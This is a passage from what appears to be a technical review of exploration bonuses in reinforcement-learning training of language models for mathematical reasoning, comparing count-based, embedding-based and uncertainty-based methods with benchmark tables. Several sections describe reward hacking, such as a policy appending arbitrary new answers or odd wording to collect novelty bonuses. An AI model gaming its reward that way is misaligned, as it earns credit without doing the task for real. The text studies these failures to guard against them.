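Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, provide separate evidence of interference between problems. They collected correct solutions written by the base model and found that the policy became less likely to produce them as it trained. Between pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in this likelihood coincided with larger drops in pass@128. The policy may still be able to solve problems whose old solutions have become less likely, since it may have found other ways to write the answer.

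Their clearest example concerns the Qwen2.5-Math models, which solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and training made the models use it almost everywhere. The models largely stopped writing code even on Minerva, where code had been more accurate at the start.

Nguyen and colleagues train only on problems that the model gets wrong when it always chooses the most likely token, and they add a penalty for forgetting the base model's responses. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, their method reached a pass@256 of 71.7%, compared with 60.7% for GRPO and 66.9% for the base model. Its pass@1 was slightly higher than GRPO's. Because the method changes both the data and the penalty, the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

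Training on a single problem can severely impair a model's performance on others. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), further training of Qwen3-VL-8B on one problem raised its success from 11 out of 16 attempts to all 16, but its success on a family of problems it had already mastered fell from 64 out of 64 to 23.

### The bonus and its baselines

To counter the loss of variety, Song and colleagues add a bonus to each response's GRPO advantage. If the policy has given answer a to question x a total of N(x, a) times during training, the bonus is

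$$b(x,a) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right)$$

An answer that the policy has given once gets a bonus of 1, one given four times gets 0.5, and one given 100 times gets 0.1. The bonus is then multiplied by a coefficient c, which was 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen.

The bonus matters most when all eight responses are wrong, because GRPO alone would then learn nothing. Adding the bonus after GRPO's normalisation keeps it small in these groups. If it were added to the reward instead, dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge the differences between bonuses to the size of ordinary advantages, however small c was.

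A model could exploit the bonus by reasoning as usual and then writing an arbitrary new number at the end. To prevent this *bonus hacking*, Song and colleagues mask the answer tokens, so the update applies only to the reasoning before them.

The plain bonus helped the policy solve more training questions in every setting, especially on the harder dataset. On test questions, it clearly helped only Llama trained on the easy dataset. Song and colleagues suggest that the usual justification for UCB, that repeated pulls give a better estimate of an arm's value when payouts are random, does not apply to mathematics. A wrong answer is always wrong, so one attempt is enough, yet the bonus continues to reward the policy for returning to it. They suspect that these wasted visits hurt performance on new questions.

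Subtracting a baseline from the bonus allows the signal to be negative too. The first version, UCB-Mean, subtracts the average bonus of the other responses in the group. If seven responses give an answer with a count of 100 and the eighth gives one with a count of 25, the eighth gets a signal of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, although its answer is hardly new. If all eight give the same answer, every signal is zero.

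The second version, UCB-Con, subtracts a constant b₀. With b₀ = 0.5, the signal changes sign at four visits:

| Times the policy has given the answer | Bonus | Signal with b₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | +0.21 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

Subtracting a constant leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged but changes individual updates. If all eight responses repeat a wrong answer that the policy has given 100 times, the plain bonus makes that answer slightly more likely, whereas UCB-Con makes it less likely and so shifts probability to answers outside the group.

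When all eight responses in a group are correct, UCB-Con would discourage the right answer because it usually has a high count. Song and colleagues therefore switch off the exploration signal for these groups in both versions.

UCB-Con subtracts a baseline b₀ from the bonus. The experiments used b₀ = 0.5 on the medium dataset and b₀ = 1 on the easy one. The bonus never exceeds 1, so on the easy dataset the signal was never positive and UCB-Con only penalized repeated answers.

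### Penalising repeats within a batch

Another method, called Batch, ignores the history and compares only the n responses in the current group:

$$b_i = -\frac{1}{n}\,\big(\text{number of other responses with the same answer}\big)$$

If five of eight responses answer 466, two answer 532 and one answers 400, the penalties for those answers are −0.5, −0.125 and 0, again multiplied by c. A positive version, which gave a bonus of 1 to answers unique within the group, brought no meaningful improvement. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a similar bonus on a model that searches for information over several turns. The model received the bonus when it retrieved a set of pages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. This produced no clear gain, although a hardware conflict ended the run early.

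A repeated answer also increases the penalties on the other responses that gave it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an update that counts only a response's own penalty against it gives repetition half the weight it has in the group's total reward. If the penalty went through GRPO's group-mean baseline, the weight would fall to three-sevenths in groups of eight and to zero in groups of two. With groups of eight, a larger coefficient can compensate.

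### Test results

Song and colleagues trained with groups of eight and three random seeds per setting. They tested on MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, drawing 32 responses per question. These are the average pass@1 and pass@32 at the end of training, in per cent:

| Method | Llama, easy | Llama, medium | Qwen, easy | Qwen, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
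| Plain bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| UCB-Mean | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| UCB-Con | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

Batch had a higher pass@32 than GRPO in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.8 points. UCB-Con improved pass@1 in all four, by 1.0 to 4.6 points, but lowered pass@32 for Qwen on the easy dataset. Some of these differences are within the variation between seeds. Solving one more AIME problem adds about 0.8 points to an average that weights the four benchmarks equally.

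The exploration methods slowed the loss of coverage, as measured by pass@32, but did not raise its peak. Averaged over the four settings, peak pass@32 was 55.0% for GRPO, 55.0% for UCB-Con and 54.9% for Batch. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.3%, 49.4% and 51.0%. The exploration methods did raise peak accuracy on a single attempt, which averaged 30.9% for GRPO, 32.5% for UCB-Con and 31.8% for Batch. This is modest evidence that GRPO had converged prematurely.

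Song and colleagues also trained Llama on 996 questions that the base model had failed to solve in 512 attempts. On these questions, the exploration methods had a larger advantage over GRPO in questions solved and answers tried, but no method, including GRPO, meaningfully improved the test results.

Hwang and Hwang (*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, 2026) found a sharper trade-off in training without an answer key, where the reward favours the group's most common answer. A bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the samples and raised pass@32 on MATH-500, but lowered pass@1. They also prove that, in a simplified model, exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it can keep a right answer available but cannot move it ahead of a more common wrong one.

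### Exploring over time and varying at once

UCB-Con's count-based bonus encourages *historical exploration*, which means trying many answers over the course of training. Batch instead encourages *batch exploration*, which means giving varied answers at a single moment, as is needed for a high pass@k at large k at test time. In classical reinforcement learning, exploration is usually a way to find one best policy, which may well be deterministic.

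Song and colleagues give an example of how the historical bonus and the batch penalty can each fail. A policy could maximise the historical bonus by giving eight copies of whichever answer has the lowest count, then switching to another answer in the next pass. It would cover many answers over time but only one in each pass. A policy could avoid the batch penalty by repeating one set of eight different wrong answers in every pass, so it would never try a new answer.

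The number of distinct answers in a group of eight, averaged over two seeds, fits this distinction:

| Method | Solved questions | Unsolved questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 | 2.88 |
| UCB-Con | 2.27 | 4.86 | 2.93 |
| Batch | 2.28 | 5.39 | 3.23 |

UCB-Con produced hardly more variety within a group than GRPO, but over all of training it solved more questions and tried more answers than Batch. In practice the two kinds of exploration may help each other, since trying more answers over time gives each group more answers to draw on.

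Batch achieved its gains with little extra entropy. At step 400 of training Qwen on the medium dataset, average entropy was 0.125 for Batch and 0.095 for GRPO, a difference no larger than the variation between seeds.

### Two theorems about answers and texts

Song and colleagues also analyse a bandit with K arms, representing reasoning texts, and a much smaller number of outcomes, m, representing final answers. An arm's average reward depends only on its outcome. The theorems concern *regret*, the expected reward lost over T pulls compared with always choosing the best outcome.

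The first theorem is that, for any algorithm, there is a bandit of this kind on which regret is at least proportional to the smaller of T and K. Knowing that there are few possible answers doesn't help if only one text leads to the right answer, because the learner may have to try a large share of the texts to find it.

The second theorem assumes *strong generalisation*, meaning that once the learner has seen one text that leads to an answer, it can identify every other text that leads to the same answer, and can choose or avoid them all. The learner then needs at most m pulls to discover every answer, and a UCB rule over answers keeps regret to at most order √(mT log T), regardless of the number of texts.

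Song and colleagues acknowledge that strong generalisation is unrealistic and also analyse a weaker version, in which seeing an answer lets the learner rule out only some of the texts that lead to it. If one text in 1,000 is right and the learner can rule out 90% of the wrong ones, the bound on the expected number of attempts falls from 1,000 to about 100.

Whether a language model satisfies this assumption about the learner is an empirical question. The theorem's algorithm can also list all the texts and delete some of them, whereas a language model can only make some responses less likely. Even so, most of the saving in the analysis comes from avoiding answers the learner has already tried, which suggests why negative signals might help.

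### Where answer counts fall short

Answer counts work only when a task has short final answers that a program can compare. A proof has no such answer and is only valid or invalid, so counting outcomes does not show which arguments the model has tried. For open-ended writing, some methods replace answer matching with a measure of similarity. *Creative Priming* (2026) compares two such methods. One measures the distance between numerical representations of the responses, and the other uses a trained classifier to judge whether responses are equivalent.

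Even in mathematics, different strategies can produce the same final answer. In the divisibility problem, inclusion–exclusion and counting in blocks of 15 both lead to 400. Every correct use of inclusion–exclusion raises the count for 400 and so lowers the bonus for counting in blocks, even if the policy has hardly ever tried it. Batch treats the two solutions as repeats. Neither bonus can therefore prevent a policy from losing one of two correct strategies that lead to the same answer. In the table of distinct answers, both bonuses left the number of answers to solved questions unchanged, but these counts cannot show whether the policy lost any methods for solving them.

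Different answers can also come from the same strategy. A policy that always used inclusion–exclusion but made a new arithmetic slip each time would keep producing new answers and collecting the bonus. Masking the final answer doesn't prevent this when the slip comes earlier in the reasoning. In *The Past Is Not Past*, Liu and colleagues criticise answer-level histories for not tracking reasoning in enough detail, and group responses by the model's internal signals instead.

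## Bonuses for unfamiliar reasoning

A bonus can favour the rarer of two methods that give the same answer only if it measures how unusual the reasoning is. Exact texts almost never recur, so any workable measure has to count similar responses as repeats. Similarity should depend on the method used rather than the wording.

Dai and colleagues tried *SimHash*, a standard method for grouping similar items into cells. They reduced each response's *hidden states*, the vectors the model computes at each token, to a single vector, the response's *embedding*, for instance by averaging them. They then multiplied the embedding by a random matrix with k rows and kept only the signs of the k results. Responses with the same signs share a cell, and a response in a cell with n visits receives a bonus proportional to 1/√n. Most responses fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts could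 not distinguish rare reasoning from common reasoning.

Dai and colleagues conclude that embeddings are poor at distinguishing complex lines of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that their method doesn't subtract the average embedding before converting each embedding into a code of signs. Each sign records which side of a random plane through the origin the embedding lies on, and two embeddings fall on different sides with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. If all embeddings share a large common part, these angles are small. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the angle is about 8°, so each sign differs only 4.5% of the time and two responses would have identical 16-sign codes nearly half the time. The hidden states may still contain the useful differences, and several later methods look for them there.

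### Learned counts

A *coin-flipping network* estimates counts without sorting states into cells. Each time a state comes up, the program flips a coin, records +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the result from the state. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of that state's flips so far. After one visit, the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After four visits, the average is ±1 with probability 1/8, ±0.5 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 3/8, so the expected square is 1/8 + 1/2 × 0.25 = 0.25. After N visits, the expected square is 1/N.

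One coin gives a very noisy estimate. A state with four visits would appear to have infinitely many whenever its flips cancelled, which happens three times in eight. The network therefore predicts d coins at once and averages the squares:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|f(s)\|^2 \approx \frac{1}{N(s)}$$

Using 20 coins instead of one reduces the standard deviation of the estimate after four visits from 0.31 to 0.07. A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so visits to one state raise the estimated counts of similar states.

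*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate in a method called MERCI. A state is the text up to a given token, which a second copy of the language model converts into a hidden state. MERCI treats 1/N as the variance of the estimated reward at that token. Variances add up along a response, so the uncertainty of the whole response is the square root of their sum. For 100 tokens with a variance of 1 each, that is 10, whereas adding the standard deviations would give 100. In practice, MERCI also divides the sum by the length of the response, which departs from the derivation but avoids rewarding responses just for being longer.

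Before computing the bonus, MERCI keeps only the highest-scoring 30% of tokens, discards isolated ones, and removes material such as code and meaningless repetition. It then sets bonuses below the group average to zero and adds the rest to the advantages. A cap like the one in the entropy-shaped advantage limits the bonus to half the advantage's absolute value. When the rollouts in a group are all right or all wrong, the advantages are zero and so is the cap, so MERCI adds no signal on problems that the policy never solves.

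Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 120 steps with GRPO and 160 with DAPO, then tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. MERCI raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO. Average pass@k, with k between 8 and 256 depending on the benchmark, rose from 65.8% to 67.4% with GRPO and from 66.9% to 69.0% with DAPO. The GRPO gain in pass@k came entirely from four extra AIME problems, since the other benchmarks fell slightly on balance.

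Training longer with plain GRPO did not close the gap. At step 260, its accuracy was 41.0% and its pass@k had fallen to 61.6%. This fits the definition of premature convergence, although the differences in accuracy are small.

In a second task, writing database queries with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MERCI recovered only part of the coverage that GRPO lost. On Spider, a benchmark outside the training data, accuracy was 74.7% with GRPO and 78.0% with MERCI. Pass@16 was 82.9% with GRPO and 85.6% with MERCI, but the model had reached 94.6% before reinforcement learning.

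The highest-scoring tokens often belonged to unusual lines of reasoning or specialised mathematical terms, but also to Python code that the model could not run. Without the filter for irrelevant material, MERCI's accuracy on mathematics fell to 38.9%, below plain GRPO. The bonus therefore rewards irrelevant text unless someone specifies in advance what to exclude, which depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues describe the extra computation as minimal, though it includes running every response through the second copy of the model.

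### Novelty as an unfamiliar direction

The *elliptical bonus* measures novelty directly from embeddings, with no network to train. If earlier responses have embeddings h₁, h₂ and so on, a new response with embedding h receives

$$b(h) = h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, λ is 1, and four earlier responses all lie at (1, 0). Σ then has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another response at (1, 0) gets a bonus of 1/5 = 0.2, while one at (0, 1) gets 1. A response in between, at (0.6, 0.8), gets 0.36/5 + 0.64 = 0.71. For a direction that has come up n times, the bonus is 1/(n + 1), so it behaves like a count that varies smoothly between directions.

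In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) call their version RepExp. It averages the last-layer hidden states over a response, then subtracts the average embedding of all responses to the same prompt. The SimHash method doesn't include this subtraction.

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the measure without any training. A model generated 6,400 answers to each question. RepExp picked one at random, then repeatedly picked the answer with the highest bonus given those already picked, without using any information about which answers were correct. They recorded how many picks a checker would have to examine before reaching a correct one. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved on random picking by more than 50% on two mathematics benchmarks, a set of programming problems and an arithmetic puzzle, with the largest gains on the hardest questions.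 For weak models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, it did no better than random picking or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states are less informative. The hidden states of a capable model therefore seem to separate useful alternatives, contrary to what the SimHash test suggested.

However, RepExp gave no improvement when the model sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look new without being any more likely to be right. RepExp also reduces only the number of answers that must be checked, since the model still has to write all 6,400. This matters when checks are expensive, as with protein sequences, which need laboratory work. RepExp reduced the average number of checks for protein sequences from 240 to 7, though the experiment used computer predictions instead of laboratory work.

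For training, Tuyls and colleagues add 0.01 times the bonus to each rollout's reward before GRPO computes the advantages. They compare a rollout only with its own group and include the rollout itself in Σ, which keeps the bonus below 1. When every rollout in a group is wrong, they leave out the bonus because including it hurt performance.

Such a small bonus makes little difference in a group with mixed rewards, but it can dominate when every rollout is correct. Suppose seven of eight correct solutions have the embedding (1, 0), the eighth has (0, 1), and λ is 1. Ignoring the subtraction of the average, their bonuses are 0.125 and 0.5, so their rewards are 1.00125 and 1.005. GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of −0.38 and +2.65, the same as for one success and seven failures. Plain GRPO would learn nothing from this group, whereas RepExp strongly reinforces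 the unusual solution, which counters the tendency to settle on one of several good strategies. But the division magnifies any difference, so if all eight solutions used the same method, RepExp would reward the most unusual wording.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with groups of eight responses and three random seeds, and tested it on GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2024. GRPO solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts per problem. RepExp matched or exceeded the base model there, with limited losses when attempts were few. On AIME 2024, RepExp solved as many problems in 80 attempts as GRPO did in 256. It also overtook a method that rewards correct responses for being unlikely under the policy, though on AIME only beyond 64 attempts.

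The base model assigned lower probability to RepExp's responses than to GRPO's. Tuyls and colleagues see this as a sign of new behaviour, but odd wording would also lower the probability, so the preserved coverage is better evidence. Each training step took 1.37 times as long as with GRPO because RepExp runs the responses through the base model to obtain their hidden states. Using the current policy's hidden states would avoid this extra pass.

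### Prediction error as novelty

*Random network distillation* measures novelty with two small networks of the same design. The target network has fixed random weights, so it always gives the same arbitrary output for a given input. The predictor network learns to reproduce those outputs for the inputs that come up during training. It becomes accurate on familiar inputs but remains inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so the squared difference between the two outputs can serve as a bonus.

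IMAGINE, the method in *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), applies this to complete responses. Applying it at every token would bias the predictor towards short texts, because every response has a tenth token but only long ones have a 700th. It would also take a lot of computation, since five responses of 253 to 701 tokens would give the predictor 2,434 training inputs, whereas IMAGINE gives it five.

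IMAGINE awards the bonus only to wrong responses, to encourage new attempts at unsolved problems without disturbing solutions that already work. It rescales the bonuses in each batch to between 0 and 0.5 and reduces them as training continues.

It also adds the bonus after GRPO has computed the advantages. Suppose all five rollouts in a group are wrong and have bonuses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the program added these to the rewards, GRPO would turn them into advantages from −1.41 to +1.41 and penalize the more familiar responses. Adding the bonuses afterwards keeps them small and positive, and does not affect the advantages of correct responses in other groups.

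Under this arrangement, the update also reinforces wrong answers. In the all-wrong group, it reinforces every response, and it may well reinforce incoherent text the most. In a group of five with one success, a wrong response has an advantage of −0.5, which the largest possible bonus cancels.

IMAGINE probably rewards new wording more than new strategies. Its networks have only three small layers and do not use the language model's hidden states, so they start with no information about which texts mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues argue that IMAGINE makes reasoning more diverse because the predictor's error falls more slowly than with GRPO. But IMAGINE rewards this error, so its slower fall is weak evidence of new reasoning methods.

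They trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Over five runs, average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.8% with GRPO to 82.5% with their method. On Countdown with four numbers, it rose from 38.7% to 47.4%, with a reported spread of about five points. On an easier version with three or four numbers, it rose from 67.1% to 71.3%. The bonus alone accounted for 2.3 points of that last gain. Restricting it to wrong responses added 1.3 points, and moving it after the advantage calculation added 0.7, both less than the spread.

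The paper's abstract reports a 22.23% improvement on AIME 2024. This is a relative figure, as the policy solved 11 of the 30 problems instead of 9. Each policy's pass@8 equalled its pass@1 on this test, so seven further attempts at each problem solved no additional ones, which is surprising for a policy trained to explore. The method adds between 2% and 20% to GRPO's training time.

### Novelty among correct solutions

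Other methods reward novelty only when the answer is right, which removes the incentive to produce unusual failures. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) embeds each response with a small separate model and compares it with others in its group and with recent correct responses to the same problem. A correct response receives a bonus of 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to those responses, which is added to the advantage after GRPO's normalisation. In the divisibility problem, a correct block count could therefore receive a larger advantage than the familiar method even if all eight rollouts were correct, provided the embeddings distinguish the two.

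The bonus does nothing when every rollout in a group is wrong, so ExTra handles those groups separately. It selects a partial solution that the policy generated with low average entropy and later has the policy continue from there.

Hu and colleagues tested ExTra, which combines a novelty bonus with a procedure for restarting from partial solutions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with groups of six and evaluated it on six mathematics benchmarks. Average pass@1 was 47.1% with GRPO, 51.1% with the novelty bonus and 52.0% with both parts of ExTra. The corresponding pass@16 averages were 66.4%, 70.6% and 73.2%. The restart procedure lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points when used alone, so the bonus appears to be more important. Nine extra AIME problems account for about three-quarters of ExTra's gain in pass@16. The gains were smaller with Nemotron-1.5B, whose pass@1 rose from 57.9% to 58.9% and pass@16 from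 77.2% to 79.8%.

Hu and colleagues also kept the restart procedure and changed how the bonus measured novelty:

| Measure of novelty | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| No novelty bonus | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| How unlikely the response was under the policy | 49.4 | 67.9 |
| New four-token sequences | 51.0 | 68.2 |
| Distance between embeddings | 52.0 | 73.2 |

This is the most direct test of whether a bonus works better when it measures more than wording. Rewarding new token sequences produced three of the four points gained in pass@1, but only three of the eight gained in pass@16. Embeddings evidently capture something that helps coverage, although distance between embeddings can also reflect a change of topic or style. When the bonus had five times its usual weight, pass@1 fell to 41.6% and pass@16 to 60.9%, both below plain GRPO, even though wrong answers earned no bonus.

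Embedding the responses took about 200 seconds per training step, compared with 37 for counting token sequences. The restart procedure took another 127.

XRPO (2025) also gives a novelty bonus only to correct rollouts, but it measures novelty by how unlikely the policy was to produce them. This needs no embedding model. However, odd phrasing lowers a response's probability just as an unusual idea does. Likelihood was also the weakest of the three measures Hu and colleagues compared.

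DARLING (2025) addresses the problem of wording more directly by training a classifier to judge whether two responses are equivalent in meaning. According to Tuyls and colleagues, the classifier's score then scales the reward in GRPO. Suppose seven correct rollouts use inclusion–exclusion, an eighth counts in blocks, and the program multiplies each reward by the share of other rollouts that the classifier considers different. If the classifier recognises the two methods, the block count keeps its full reward of 1 and each of the others gets 1/7. A nonsensical response with a wrong answer earns nothing because its reward is zero before scaling.

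The result depends on which solutions the classifier has learned to treat as equivalent. If its training examples label solutions as equivalent whenever they reach the same conclusion, it will treat two different proofs of the same theorem as repeats. Developers also have to train the classifier and run it on pairs of responses, and a group of eight responses has 28 pairs.

### Changing what the policy samples

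All these bonuses depend on the policy producing an unusual response in the first place. EEPO (2025) intervenes earlier by sampling some responses, temporarily training the policy to make them less likely, and then sampling more from the altered policy. If the early samples all use inclusion–exclusion, the later ones may be more likely to count in blocks. They may also use inclusion–exclusion in different words, because unlearning a text makes its particular tokens less likely and need not suppress the idea behind them. Too much unlearning could make the later samples incoherent. The outcome reward would still mark most of those wrong, but generating them would use computation in addition to what the unlearning step requires.

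Learned counts can also direct sampling. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies them to *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of partial solutions and repeatedly extends the branch with the best combination of estimated value and a UCB-style bonus for few visits. Because each branch normally has its own counter, two wordings of the same method each receive the bonus separately. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues prove that separate counters lead in the long run to m times as much regret as shared ones in a bandit where every inferior strategy has m equivalent versions.

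The study's remedy is a coin-flipping network that takes the policy's hidden states as input, so that similar branches share counts. This sharing depends partly on the line of reasoning. After 16 updates on one branch, estimated counts rose by 5.5% for other branches with the same line of reasoning and fell by 3.2% for branches with a different one. Branches with similar counts also tended to have similar embeddings, but the correlation was only 0.25 to 0.36.

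The learned counts improved accuracy when used in test-time search. On five mathematics competitions, Zhang and colleagues kept the trained policy fixed and replaced only the counts used in the search. Average accuracy rose by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. On seven question-answering tasks that required looking up documents, the gain was only about half a point. The search trees for those tasks had fewer distinct branches, so there was less to gain from sharing counts.

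The same study compares several training methods on an equal footing. These are the average accuracies in the mathematics competitions when the trained models answered without tree search:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 21.6 | 52.0 |
| DAPO with an entropy-shaped advantage | 23.9 | 53.4 |
| DAPO with IMAGINE | 21.8 | 53.1 |
| DAPO with MERCI | 23.5 | 53.8 |
| Tree search with ordinary counts | 22.3 | 53.3 |
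| Tree search with learned counts | 24.3 | 54.0 |

MERCI improved on DAPO by 1.9 points with both models, and IMAGINE by 0.2 and 1.1. The entropy-shaped advantage, which keeps no record of past responses, gained 2.3 and 1.4 points, about the same on average as MERCI. On these two models, tracking past reasoning gave no clear benefit over using the policy's current uncertainty.

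## Bonuses for the model's own uncertainty

A bonus based on the model's current uncertainty needs no record of past responses, but it can reward different kinds of uncertainty. One kind is about what to write next. At the start of the divisibility problem, for example, the policy might give "First" and "We" a probability of 0.5 each. This entropy of 0.69 nats reflects only a choice of wording, and it could last through all of training because neither word affects the answer. Another kind is about whether a line of reasoning will reach the right answer.

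In classical exploration theory, an action earns a bonus only for uncertainty about its success that more data would remove. A bandit arm that has succeeded on half of 10,000 pulls is as unpredictable as a coin flip, but a UCB rule gives it almost no bonus because its success rate is already well known. Statisticians call the removable uncertainty *epistemic* and the remaining randomness *aleatoric*. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single network's entropy mixes the two, and that separating them requires measuring disagreement among several differently trained versions of the network.

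Dai and colleagues proposed *Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (CDE) after their SimHash test failed. It has one bonus for uncertainty about the text and another for uncertainty about success.

### Rewarding surprising responses

The first bonus is a response's average negative log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of its perplexity:

$$B(o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

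A correct response has a reward r of +1 and a wrong one −1. The program adds the bonus before GRPO computes the advantages:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega\,\min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

Dai and colleagues set κ = 3 and α = 1, so the bonus never exceeds a third of the reward's size if the weight ω is at most 1. They reduce ω during training.

Suppose ω is 1 and a group contains four responses, two with B = 0.05 (confident) and two with B = 0.30 (unsure):

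| Response | Reward | Reward with bonus | GRPO advantage | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unsure | +1 | +1.30 | +1 | +1.12 |
| Correct, confident | +1 | +1.05 | +1 | +0.87 |
| Wrong, unsure | −1 | −0.70 | −1 | −0.87 |
| Wrong, confident | −1 | −0.95 | −1 | −1.12 |

Correct responses that the model is unsure of gain the most, and wrong responses that it is confident in lose the most. Dai and colleagues prove the same ordering for an idealised update that multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. This result follows almost directly from the definition of the bonus.

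Entropy is a property of the whole next-token distribution, so an entropy bonus doesn't make this distinction. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 whichever token the model samples, but the negative log-probability is 0.11 for the first and 2.30 for the second. If the first token leads to a confident error, the perplexity bonus is therefore smaller than it would have been for the second.

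But the two bonuses are similar. The probability-weighted average of 0.11 and 2.30 is again 0.325. Without the cap, and for responses of equal length, the average policy-gradient update from the perplexity bonus is the one that raises the entropy of whole responses. CDE therefore differs from an entropy bonus mainly in its cap, its decay and how it interacts with GRPO's normalisation.

The normalisation also weakens the cap. When every response in a group is wrong, the cap keeps all the rewards negative. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in the bonus, as it does with RepExp, so the most surprising error can still get a large positive advantage.

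### The gain on AIME and the need for decay

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps on the DAPO problems, with groups of eight and responses of up to about 3,000 tokens. They tested it on MATH, AMC 2023 and two years of AIME, and compared several schedules for ω. The staircase schedule keeps ω high at first and then cuts it abruptly:

| Method | Average accuracy, four benchmarks | Average accuracy, AIME 2024 and 2025 | Pass@16, AIME 2024 |
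|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2 | 20.9 | 41.9 |
| Bonus, no decay | 48.2 | 21.6 | 39.0 |
| Bonus, linear decay | 48.7 | 21.7 | 40.4 |
| Bonus, cosine decay | 49.7 | 22.0 | 44.9 |
| Bonus, staircase decay | 50.6 | 23.4 | 48.5 |

The paper's headline result is a gain of about 3 points on AIME. The gain here is 2.5 points, which is less than one problem out of 30. Dai and colleagues give no results from repeated runs, so much of the gain could be due to chance.

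A constant perplexity bonus left average accuracy unchanged and lowered pass@16 on AMC and both AIME tests. A bonus for epistemic uncertainty would shrink by itself as data accumulated, but a policy can keep producing surprising text indefinitely, so the perplexity bonus has to be reduced on a set schedule.

### Calibration collapse

Early in training, correct responses had lower perplexity on average than wrong ones, so the policy's confidence gave some indication of whether it was right. Under plain GRPO this gap shrank and then vanished, which Dai and colleagues call *calibration collapse*. With the perplexity bonus, the gap lasted throughout training. But these averages mix easy and hard problems, so a change in which problems the policy still got wrong could explain part of the pattern.

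Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, avoid this by comparing responses to the same question. They measure how often a correct response has lower perplexity than a wrong one, where 0.5 means that confidence does not help tell them apart. The measure fell during GRPO training while accuracy rose, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B it ended at 0.54 on AIME 2025.

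They trace the fall to GRPO's advantages, which depend only on rewards. On average, the update increases the difference in log-probability between correct and wrong responses. It can do this by widening the gap where the correct response is already more likely, without correcting confident errors.

Overconfidence also appears under a different measure. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and found that its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while a measure of how far confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their theoretical explanation, that maximising accuracy forces all probability onto a single correct response, is less convincing because any spread over correct responses is equally accurate.

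CDE may not fix the problem well. Wang and colleagues, who developed a competing method called CAPO, report that CDE brought only limited improvements in calibration. They also used confidence to select among sampled answers to AIME problems, where better calibration should help. CDE scored 16.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 31.7% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 20.3% and 33.3% for GRPO. These gaps are only about two problems and one problem out of 60.

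Like CDE, CAPO gives more weight to unsure correct responses and confident wrong ones, but it excludes extreme cases. It ignores correct responses with a perplexity above 2.5 under the base model, because they are probably lucky guesses, and wrong responses with a perplexity below 1.05, because their reasoning is probably sound apart from a small slip. When Wang and colleagues removed this filter, entropy rose slowly and accuracy stopped improving or fell.

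CDE's cap takes effect at a perplexity of about 1.4, so moderately odd and very odd responses get the same full bonus. Like XRPO's bonus, CDE's does not distinguish a new idea from an unusual phrase. Wrong responses also receive CDE's bonus, so it can favour odd mistakes.

### Disagreement among value heads

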